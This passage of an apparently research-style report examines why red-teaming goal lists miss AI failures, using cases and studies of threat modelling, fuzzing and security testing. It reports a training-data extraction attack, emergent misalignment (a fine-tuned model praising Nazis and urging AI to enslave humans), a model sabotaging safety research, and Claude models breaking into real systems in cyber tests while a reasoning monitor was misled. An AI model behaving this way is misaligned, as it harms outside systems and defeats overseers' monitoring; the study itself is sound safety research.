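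*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* also distinguishes this attack from the flaw behind it. A developer can block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model will still have memorised its training data. A later version of the research, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), presents two attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples.

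### Bad code and praise for Nazis

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who were bored.

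Betley told Quanta Magazine, "It was like a totally accidental finding" (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The team had been studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When asked to rate itself out of 100, the model gave the security of its code 15 and its alignment with human values 40, so the researchers decided to check its alignment. They first tried a standard test, a request for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. Disturbing answers appeared only when they asked harmless questions, such as what the model wished for.

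Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no earlier theory or argument that predicted the effect.

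This is the best evidence in these cases that people failed to foresee a result, because the team collected the opinions before hindsight could affect them. But Evans calls it a "little survey", and the participants rated results that someone else had already put into words. The survey therefore shows that they considered the result unlikely, but not that they couldn't have stated it. That fits the weak thesis, since a person with room for 200 goals probably won't use one on something that seems so unlikely.

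Nobody foresaw that teaching a model to write bad code could make it hostile to humans, though "says that AI should rule humans" would be an obvious goal for any red team. After this training, the model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, so ten replies would have had an 89% chance of including at least one. On a larger set the rate was 5.9%, and 50 replies would have had a 95% chance. The missing step was to test a model for hostility to humans after training it on bad code.

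The refused napalm request suggests a weakness in lists of goals. This model could have done well on a list of forbidden requests, while a general judge reading its answers to everyday questions would have flagged many of them. But the judge would have seen those answers only if the searches had included everyday questions, and an attacker that has learned to write elaborate attacks may not try questions as simple as "What is your wish?"

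The effect mostly disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. OpenAI's researchers found evidence that models pick up various personas from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers can strengthen a malicious one. More fine-tuning can reverse this. Evans also describes a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research. More worryingly, he says that some Anthropic models trained to comply with every request turned out to be somewhat misaligned, and that the company had been using them internally without knowing this.

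Rates of emergent misalignment vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. The training data may not need to be harmful. In *Position* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual aesthetic and scatological preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent replies. An earlier team found a similar rate, 4%, with misaligned code, although differences between the models make this a rough comparison. If the result holds up, developers can't tell which models need testing just by checking the training data for harmful content.

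### Goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no evaluation or training statistic revealed the habit. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, so the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. The company then found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

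The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit got worse with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it favoured answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other replies. The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, probably partly because OpenAI used model-written answers as training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to keep the creatures out.

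It is hard to imagine anyone listing "mentions goblins too often" as a failure before testing. People recognise it only after seeing goblins in many replies, so a judge that reads replies one at a time would miss it, as with the metaphors about time. Comparing word counts between successive models could have revealed the habit without anyone having to think of goblins, and the same method would work for other verbal tics.

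### Break-ins during a simulated exercise

A much more serious case from 2026 involved failure modes the developer already knew about. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

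Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning old transcripts of its tests. It attributes them to the models' tendencies to explain away evidence that the internet was real and to pursue their task recklessly. Its earlier reports had described milder forms of both, so it doesn't consider either a new failure mode. But its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. In particular, it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits.

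Once Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A single run would probably have exposed the problem in Mythos 5. Anthropic had already described these failure modes, but its earlier tests lacked a situation that would produce them. Red teaming that attaches goals to existing tasks, as GPT-Red does, can miss the same failures if no task puts the model in that situation.

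A general judge might also have missed the worst incident. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

### Whether hindsight makes these failures look easy

Some of these failures could have been listed as goals in advance, because people already knew about that kind of failure. OpenAI had discouraged sycophancy in writing before the update, researchers had tests for leaked training data before the repeated-word attack, and Anthropic had reported recklessness in earlier models. The same claim is much weaker for glitch tokens, emergent misalignment and goblins, because it relies on a judgment about what people would have thought of, and any failure is easy to state once somebody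 has described it.

The reaction to emergent misalignment shows how unreliable that sense can be. thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment* records that a number of people on Twitter called the result obvious, and that Evans answered one of them by pointing to the survey. One commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was surprised anyway. He had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would upset others in unpredictable ways. This was correct, but a tester couldn't have used it to decide what to look for.

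Forecasts made without knowing the outcome are a better guide than recollections to whether a failure could have been foreseen. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and asked forecasters whether each dataset would noticeably increase a named failure mode, such as sycophancy. The score was how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and a system built for the task scored 0.80. This was in September 2026, a year and a half after the discovery of emergent misalignment, and the forecasters were told which failure mode to consider.

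Knowing that a failure exists doesn't make it easy to predict where it will occur, but a tester can list a failure as a goal without predicting it. If trying a goal costs a few cents, a tester can reasonably include hundreds that will probably find nothing. The forecasting results are therefore a reason to try more goals on more models, and they offer little support for the idea that some failures can't be stated in advance.

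### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The opposite objection is that these cases are famous because tests missed them. When a red team catches a failure before launch, the developer usually fixes it quietly or at most mentions it in a technical report. Suppose one developer's list covers 95% of the failure modes that matter and another's covers 50%. Both developers will occasionally have an embarrassing surprise, and someone who collects only the surprises can't tell which list is better. The collection also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, which would make the lists look worse.

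Anthropic's investigation is unusual in reporting how many transcripts it searched, which allows a rate to be calculated, but the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents comprising six runs, or one run in 23,500. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe. All four incidents together comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures the share of failure modes that Anthropic's tests missed. The larger scan also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was itself a search for a predefined failure and would have missed failures without those signs.

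These cases also don't compare two-stage searches with single-stage ones. Most of the tests involved weren't automated red teaming, and the discoveries came from users, staff, researchers working on something else and a search of old transcripts. The cases make the weak thesis plausible by showing that lists of failure goals can omit important failures, but they don't show how many of those failures an attacker with a general judge would have found.

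A developer could better estimate how often new failure modes fall outside its goals by recording every one reported over a year, from any source, and checking each against the list of goals from the start of that year. The estimate would still leave out unreported failures, and there could be many. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users when Nasr and colleagues published their attack, and as far as the researchers could tell, none had noticed how readily it output its training data.

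## What threat modelling finds and misses

A collection of surprises can't show what share of failures a list leaves out. To measure that share, researchers need a fuller list for comparison, which they have had in studies of threat modelling. In threat modelling, a team studies a description of a system, often before the system is finished, lists the ways an attacker could misuse it, and then decides what to do about each threat.

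The list often guides later attacks, much as a list of goals guides an attacker model. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations. One called a threat model an excellent basis for a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the system. Two said it would help to invite colleagues who respond to real break-ins to threat modelling sessions, since they know which weaknesses attackers use. But those colleagues rarely have time, so the people writing the list may not hear about failures that have already happened.

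### From a diagram to a list of threats

Microsoft's STRIDE is one of the most popular methods. Its name is an acronym for six categories of threat:

- Spoofing is posing as another user or program.
- Tampering is changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation is being able to deny having done something.
- Information disclosure is obtaining private information.
- Denial of service is making something unavailable to its users.
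- Elevation of privilege is gaining access that the system reserves for others.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had students apply the technique to an online newspaper. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how information travels between users, programs and databases. They also write down assumptions about security, for example that the connections are unencrypted.

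A table then gives the categories to consider for each part of the diagram:

| Part of the diagram | Example | Categories to consider |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A subscriber | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | An article on its way to a subscriber | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | The database of articles | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
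| Process | The program that assembles an edition | All six |

For each pairing of a part with a category, the analyst looks up a threat tree. The tree starts with a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and branches into more specific ones, ending in the most specific, called leaves. The standard reference book has 12 such trees. The analyst drops any leaves that the assumptions rule out. If the connections are unencrypted, for example, attacks on weak encryption don't apply. The analyst then documents each remaining threat. The students did this with misuse cases, which describe an attack step by step and note where the system could prevent or detect it.

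The table directs most of the work to three of the categories: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Three of the student teams drew diagrams with two processes, one data store, one external entity and six data flows. That makes 35 pairings to check, 27 of them in these three categories. The trees for these categories are also larger, and the students found more threats of these types than of the other three. The emphasis comes largely from the number of data flows in the diagram, not from how much harm each threat could do, though it may be sensible for a newspaper. garak's list of goals is similarly weighted towards offensive language.

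### Overlooking threats in the catalogue

In the first two years of the study, ten teams, with 41 students in total, each spent about 25 hours on the newspaper. Two experts decided which leaves of the trees applied, about 60 for most teams, and checked every threat the teams reported. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that a team reported, averaged only 0.36. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall was 0.31.

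The average recall of 0.36 overstates how well the typical team did, since the median recall of the ten teams was about 0.26. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The number of correct threats a team found had no clear relation to the time it spent.

The students apparently didn't realise how much they had missed. They rated drawing the diagram and matching its parts to categories as easy, and finding and documenting the threats as of normal difficulty. Scandariato and colleagues inferred from these ratings, and from talking to the students at their exams, that the students were overconfident. The students' own estimates of how complete their lists were would have been better evidence, but the researchers didn't ask for them. Teams that rated finding threats as harder found more of them. Perhaps they were more aware of what they might be missing, or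 the task felt harder because they did more of it.

All these misses were threats in the method's own catalogue, which the students had to work from, so the study shows that people overlook threats already listed for them. It didn't measure whether they missed threats outside the catalogue, and the teams could have received the same scores even if the trees had omitted half of the real threats to the newspaper. A report also had to match a leaf to count as correct, so a team that thought of a real threat missing from the trees would have lost precision. This probably didn't happen often. The experts looked closely at the errors in the repudiation category, where they were most common, and found mostly vague or unrealistic scenarios and threats that the assumptions had ruled out.

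How easily testers could avoid these misses depends on their cause. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two categories with the most misses and found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting; the number of threats seemed to have overwhelmed them. If misses are haphazard, combining several teams' lists works well. Suppose each team has a 36% chance of finding any given threat, independently of the others. Four teams would then find 83% of the threats (1 − 0.64^4). If all four overlooked the same ones, combining their lists would add nothing. Separate sessions of one language model are probably closer to the second case, because they tend to start with similar ideas, as Deng and colleagues found for fitness products.

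In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students went through a diagram either part by part or interaction by interaction. The order of analysis made no significant difference to precision or to the number of correct threats found per hour. With both variants, the students again found relatively few repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats. The replication didn't measure recall, and accounts of the original experiment conflict on whether recall differed between the variants.

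The catalogue does seem to have helped people think of threats, which suggests that a list can widen a search as well as narrow it. In the third year of the newspaper study, the students wrote requirements for logins and access control before and after using STRIDE. The first time, they assumed that the system would know who its users were, although their instructions told them to deal with this, and none of their access rules covered deleting information. After the analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for subscribers to check that they had reached the real newspaper. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

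### Setting priorities first

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of using STRIDE at a vehicle manufacturer. Two teams analysed a system that let drivers and mechanics update a vehicle's software through a phone app. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, listing threats and then ranking them. A team of four used a variant that starts by deciding which assets matter most. It then traces those assets through a diagram of the system, considers only threats to their high-priority security objectives, and skips parts that the team assumes are already protected.

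The team that set priorities first found 8 high-priority threats, including all 4 that the other team found. It missed 2 medium-priority and 4 low-priority threats that the other team found. The teams found almost the same number of correct threats in total, 13 and 12.

The team missed six threats, only three of them because of the rules for skipping parts of the system. It considered the other three but judged the attacks infeasible. Choosing priorities first therefore led the team to miss one medium-priority and two low-priority threats.

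The ordinary team missed threats for a different reason. A team can list a failure and still miss it because nobody works out how to cause it. The ordinary team documented 27 threats, but 15 descriptions were too vague to assess, such as a note that the phone could be hacked. The other team spent longer working out how each attack would proceed. For at least one high-priority threat, the ordinary team had written something down but hadn't found a workable attack. Elsewhere it had looked and found nothing, writing, for instance, "Repudiation is not a problem."

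A comparison of two teams is enough to show that setting priorities first doesn't always sacrifice important threats, but too small to show its usual effect. Ten student teams using the same method on parts of the same newspaper system found between 8 and 53 correct threats. In 18 of the 45 pairs of teams, one found at least twice as many as the other. The gap between 8 and 4 in the two-team comparison could easily have come from the people involved, though experienced professionals may vary less than students. The prioritising team also had an extra member, a trainee, and worked for about an hour longer. Tuma and colleagues mention team dynamics as the most important confounding factor, and note that developers of the new technique were involved.

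The measure is also somewhat circular. One of the researchers assigned the priorities, and experts from the company confirmed them. If they and the team all undervalued the same asset, a threat to it would count as low-priority, and only later events could reveal the mistake.

Both teams also worked from STRIDE's six categories, so the comparison is between a list meant to cover everything and one focused on what seems important. Neither team searched without a list, so the result isn't direct evidence about single-stage searches. But it suggests that a narrower list can help if it leaves more time for each threat.

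### Out of sight, out of mind

A tester can correct an incomplete list only after noticing that something is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper, describes an experiment on how well people notice omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The experiment used a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief) and a final one for all other problems.

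Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. The instructions warned that the branches shown probably didn't cover everything. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved the removed branches' share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

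| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students raised their estimates far too little. When the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed from the tree, the estimate for "all other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points but rose by about 6. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, apparently because the incomplete list made the whole system seem more reliable.

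With the same branches removed, the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, made 41% of the necessary correction and the students made 16%. That difference seems larger than Slovic and colleagues imply when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. The two groups included only 29 mechanics, so chance may account for some of it. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still didn't correct fully for what was missing.

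Researchers have proposed several explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, or they may be unsure what each branch covers and put a missing cause under a branch that is still there. They may also trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), partly by varying how credible the tree's source seemed. They found that the first two contributed but trust in the source did not.

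The second explanation makes the effect a little less serious, because someone who counts a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem hasn't forgotten about it. The expected shares also come from other people's guesses, not from records of breakdowns. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting a branch in two made people judge it more important, so the full tree may have led its readers to overestimate the branches it showed. The experiment doesn't establish which group's estimates were closer to the truth.

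Splitting a goal has a more direct effect in red teaming because it can change how many attempts the search makes. If the search draws every goal equally often, dividing "toxicity" into two goals doubles the attempts at it, whether or not anyone considers it twice as important.

The experiment tested how people judge a list that someone else made, so it applies more to reviewing goals than to proposing them. If a tester looks through 200 goals and decides that they cover enough, that approval may not mean much, even from an expert. A reviewer who writes down some failures before seeing the list would at least not start from its categories, and any failures missing from the list would be direct evidence of a gap.

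People also have trouble with lists they make from memory. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people estimated the number of deaths from 41 causes. Participants judged murder to be about as common as death from stroke, though strokes killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates correlated with newspaper coverage at about 0.70. The newspapers printed about three times as many articles about murder as about deaths from disease, though disease kills almost 100 times as many people. It isn't clear whether the coverage influenced people's views or reflected them. Either way, training a goal proposer on news reports could add missing harms, as in the experiment by Allaham and colleagues, but also tilt the list towards dramatic ones.

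### Language models as threat modellers

Two recent studies of STRIDE measured only whether language models put threats into the right categories. They did not measure what share of a system's threats a model finds on its own, which would be useful to know.

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how well five models categorised threats to 5G mobile networks. The highest accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 were more often right than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar when they assigned a category, but they missed more of the correct categories. The students had a similar pattern of high precision and low recall, though the models' task was much easier because someone had already found the threats.

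Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) also worked on 5G in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*. They tested eight models in 52 configurations, including small models and models adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Some answers were invalid.

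These results provide little evidence about goal proposers, because sorting threats is closer to what a judge does. A model could be good at sorting threats and bad at thinking of new ones, or the reverse. The models in the 2025 study are also well behind current ones, and small specialised models were always unlikely to be the best available.

A better test would be easy to run, because Scandariato and colleagues published the materials for their newspaper study. A researcher could give a model the same 50 pages of documentation, once with the threat trees and once without, and count how many of the applicable leaves it found each time. With the trees, a current model would probably do much better than the students, since it would only have to work through a few dozen leaves. Without them, a missed leaf would be a threat the model failed to generate, which is the kind of omission the weak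 thesis is about. But the trees come from a published book, so the model might have learned them in training. The test would also count only threats that some catalogue already contains.

### From threats to failure goals

An automated goal proposer that works from a catalogue would probably have a recall above 0.36. Applying every relevant leaf to every part of the newspaper system would have produced 214 threats on average. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst working at the students' pace would have needed up to 26 working days to do this for the largest diagram. A program can go through the same entries one at a time, without skipping any, and prompt a model to write a goal for each. If a tester instead pasted a long taxonomy into a prompt and asked for 200 varied goals, the model would choose which entries to use and could miss threats as the students did.

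A program can't fill gaps in the catalogue this way. STRIDE would cover only some of the AI failures in the previous cases. ChatGPT's copying of its training data is information disclosure. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would fit under tampering or elevation of privilege, if the analyst thought to treat the model itself as a possible intruder. The stranger's phone number would count as information disclosure if the chatbot had memorised it, but would have no category if the chatbot had made it up. Nor does any category cover an assistant that flatters its users or keeps mentioning goblins, because neither failure involves an attack and STRIDE is meant only for finding security threats. A goal proposer working only from a security catalogue would therefore leave out much of what can go wrong with a chatbot.

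Checking a system part by part can also miss failures that arise between the parts. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers had meant the systems to be independent, but the control cables ran too close together. Someone checking each cooling system separately might have found nothing wrong. An AI assistant could have a similar weakness if an email and a calendar entry were each harmless alone but misled it when it read both. To target that failure, a goal proposer would have to consider combinations of sources, and their number grows quickly. Ten sources of text make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

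Priorities help keep such a list manageable, and the vehicle study provides weak evidence that their drawbacks are small. But they work only if people know in advance what will matter. Before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, which must have seemed like a reasonable priority.

Testers can partly protect themselves by making a few attempts at goals that seem unimportant. If the judge recognises the failure, five attempts have a 97% chance of revealing one that occurs in half of attempts, but only about a 5% chance of revealing one that occurs in 1% of attempts.

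## Security testing with and without a stated target

Software testers have searched for flaws both with and without a stated target for decades. Some write down what to look for, as threat modellers do with STRIDE, and test each item. Others feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs and watch for failures. Their results help show what each kind of search misses, although a program's behaviour is usually easier to judge than a chatbot's.

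### Searching for crashes

Fuzzing is the main way to test without a stated target. A fuzzer starts with a few ordinary inputs, such as small image files for an image viewer. It alters one of them by flipping bits or deleting a chunk, runs the program on the result, and reports the input if the program crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as AFL, also records which parts of the code each input reaches. If an altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

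Suppose a program checks the first four letters of a file one at a time and crashes only if they spell FUZZ. A fuzzer that generates random files has to get all four bytes right at once, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average (256^4). In a coverage-guided search, each correct letter leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and has to find only the next letter. Finding all four would take about 1,000 attempts if the fuzzer always changed the right byte. In practice it takes more, but still far fewer than billions.

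Fuzzing is a single-stage search that uses crashes as its general test for failure and needs no hypothesis about the bug. It is also less likely than Perez and colleagues' attacker to settle on one easy failure, because it doesn't reward inputs for reaching the same code again. A language model runs nearly the same operations on every input, so tracking which code runs doesn't give a comparable signal, and searches for its failures have to measure novelty in the text instead.

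Even a fuzzer relies on a definition of failure that someone chose in advance. A crash is a broad definition that covers many bugs nobody has described. It doesn't cover a program that calculates the wrong tax or shows one patient's records to another, because the program keeps running.

### Heartbleed and the memory checker

The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, encryption software used by a large share of the world's websites. Two computers can keep a connection open by exchanging "heartbeat" messages. One sends some text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys. The flaw was released in a 2012 version of OpenSSL and became public two years later.

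Heartbleed usually didn't crash the server, because the server was reading memory it was allowed to read. A fuzzer could therefore have triggered the bug thousands of times without reporting it. A memory checker such as Google's AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and stops the program if it touches one. In 2015, the journalist Hanno Böck combined the fuzzer AFL with AddressSanitizer and found Heartbleed within hours.

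The checker raised q in the formula from about zero to nearly one. Nobody had to state the goal "reveals memory after a false length", but the checker's developers had to decide that reading beyond a block of memory is always an error. That rule is much broader than a goal, but it still misses some flaws. In another flaw from 2014, a duplicated line of code made Apple's software skip a check on a server's signature, so it could accept an impostor. Because the program neither crashed nor misused memory, a test could catch this flaw only if it included the rule that a connection with a bad signature must fail.

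### Choosing a place in the code first

In directed fuzzing, the tester first picks a location in the code, such as a recently changed line, and the fuzzer then concentrates on inputs whose execution comes close to it. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme et al., 2017) introduced AFLGo, the best-known tool of this kind.

Before the search, AFLGo calculates how many steps separate each part of the program from the chosen location. Each saved input then gets a distance d, scaled from 0 for the nearest input to 1 for the farthest. The distance determines how many new variants the fuzzer makes from that input:

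p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T, where T = 20^(−t/t_x)

multiplier = 2^(10p − 5)

Here t is the time since the search began, and t_x is roughly when the tester wants it to stop exploring widely. At the start, T is 1, so p is 0.5, every multiplier is 1, and the search favours no input. By time t_x, T has fallen to 0.05. The nearest input then has a multiplier of about 27 and the farthest about 1/27, so the nearest gets over 700 times as much effort as the farthest.

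Aiming a search at one location in the code can help when the tester has a good reason for choosing it. AFLGo triggered Heartbleed in under 20 minutes when given the code change that introduced the flaw. It also found 39 bugs in programs that other people had already fuzzed heavily. However, code far from the target is tested very little, so a bug there may take much longer to find than in a search without a target.

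The usual size of the gain is unclear. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, used 30 years of processor time to test five such tools. They found that a small change to the script that checks whether a crash comes from the intended bug can substantially change a tool's measured performance, and that most papers don't fully disclose their scripts. Some of the reported differences between tools may therefore come from differences between these scripts, just as differences in attack success rates may come from the use of different judges.

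AFLGo directs its search toward chosen locations in the code, but it still reports any crash it causes, including crashes from bugs that nobody suspected. A red-teaming goal such as "mentions winning a car" restricts both where the attacker searches and what the judge accepts, while directed fuzzing restricts only the search. The closest equivalent in red teaming would be to tell the attacker to concentrate on a chatbot's email tool, then use a general judge to look for any failure. This would still need a first stage to choose where to search, but it wouldn't need a list of failures.

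### Written plans and free exploration

Human testers also work with and without lists. In systematic testing, they follow a plan written beforehand, with exact steps and an expected result for each test. In exploratory testing, they choose each test as they go, based on experience and what they have just seen. In both, they attack the running program by hand.

*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) compared exploratory testing with a written test plan on two medical record systems, OpenEMR and Tolven. Six people explored OpenEMR for a combined 30 hours and found 12 vulnerabilities, while 15 hours of exploring Tolven revealed none. The written plan did much better. OpenEMR failed 63 of its 137 tests, and Tolven failed 37. But the plan took about 60 hours to write, compared with six to eight hours to run on each system.

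The thesis says that the plan found everything the explorers had found in OpenEMR, but the counts it reports contradict this. The explorers found two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into database queries, and the plan found only one.

Ten years later, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* They tested OpenMRS, a medical record system with almost 4 million lines of code. Students and researchers wrote 131 planned tests based on a security standard, and 62 students explored the system for three hours each. The team also used two kinds of automated scanner, one that sends malformed inputs to the running program and one that searches the source code for suspicious patterns.

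| Method | Vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Found by no other method | Risk categories covered | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 7 | 2.22 |
| Scanning the running program | 23 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 0.55 |
| Scanning the source code | 823 | 142 | 822 | 7 | 1.17 |

Student explorers found five times as many vulnerabilities as the planned tests, but in fewer categories. The categories come from a list of ten web security risks, one of which was outside the study's scope. Only the planned tests found a flaw that could let an attacker make the server send requests. More than half of the explorers' findings were cross-site scripting flaws, in which text typed into a form runs as code in someone else's browser. They found these quickly, much as an automated attacker rewarded by a safety classifier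 might keep eliciting profanity. The comparison of categories slightly favours the planned tests, though, because they are based on a standard from the same organisation that publishes the list.

The two methods didn't have equal resources either. Together, the students found the 185 vulnerabilities in about 186 hours of exploration, or about one new vulnerability per hour. The rate of 2.22 is higher because it counts a vulnerability again when different teams found it. The rate for systematic testing may include repeats too, so it isn't clear how large the explorers' real advantage was.

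The order of the work may partly explain the reversal. In the 2011 study, the explorers went first so that other methods wouldn't influence them. In the later one, the students explored at the end of a course, after they had written planned tests and used scanners on the same system. That earlier work may have taught them what to try. Elder and colleagues also had many more participants, any of whom could notice something the others missed. Neither study separates the effects of order and group size from those of differences between the systems.

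### What a plan leaves out

The contents of the two plans visibly affected which flaws they revealed. According to Elder and colleagues, 58 of the 137 tests in the older plan concerned logging, the record of who did what in the system. Of the 100 tests that the two systems failed, 66 concerned missing or inadequate records. The later plan had only five logging tests among its 131, and these revealed three flaws. Explorers found nine other logging flaws in the same system.

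This is some of the clearest evidence that testing from a list can miss failures that another search finds. Someone could have stated these failures in advance, since the older plan had dozens of tests for them, but the newer plan followed a standard that covered logging only briefly.

A list can also omit a whole class of problems. Austin examined the test scripts of an American body that certified medical record systems. Its 46 security criteria dealt mainly with features such as passwords and encryption, and none tested for mistakes in the code. Six students attacked a commercial system that had not yet been certified. They stole users' sessions and ran a program on the computers of people who opened an uploaded document. The scripts wouldn't have detected the vulnerabilities they used.

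### Why scanners miss logic flaws

Automated scanners apply rules that someone wrote for known weaknesses, although, like fuzzers, they need no plan for the particular program. The two scanners that Elder and colleagues ran on the live system had rules for 33 and 44 types of weakness, covering 68 types between them. Neither these scanners nor those for source code found any of the 12 logging flaws.

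Their developers could add more rules, but that isn't always enough. Suppose a nurse opens a patient's file and the system doesn't record it. The page loads correctly and the code contains no dangerous command. This is a flaw only because a hospital has to know who has seen the file, and that requirement isn't stated anywhere in the program. Austin concluded that finding such flaws requires testing the whole system and checking the log after each action.

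Other scanners have similar gaps. A 2010 study by Doupé et al., cited by Elder et al., compared 11 scanners and found that they reliably detected some types of vulnerability and missed others entirely. Running more scanners of the same kind therefore might not help, just as asking a second language model for failure goals may add little.

The methods overlapped very little in what they found. In the 2011 study, source-code scanning found 1,371 vulnerabilities in the two systems, and each of the other three methods found only five or six of these. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) added a third medical record system and again found that the tools' results were largely separate. In OpenMRS, only one vulnerability was found by all four methods.

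Austin reports that two students in a university class used a mixture of tools and manual testing on Tolven and found several flaws that all four methods had missed. One flaw let them insert code through five different input fields. The students could use clues from one method to decide what to try with another, which a comparison of separate methods doesn't allow.

Scanners also produce off-goal failures. One flagged eight cases of SQL injection in OpenMRS. Six were false alarms, and the other two pointed to a different flaw, patient information visible in a web address. The same scanner reported 2,537 cases of a flaw that gives access to files outside a permitted folder. None was real, but 53 led the reviewers to other types of vulnerability. The 55 alerts that led to other flaws count as successes only because people read them and corrected the labels. A judge that checked only for the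 intended flaw would have rejected them all.

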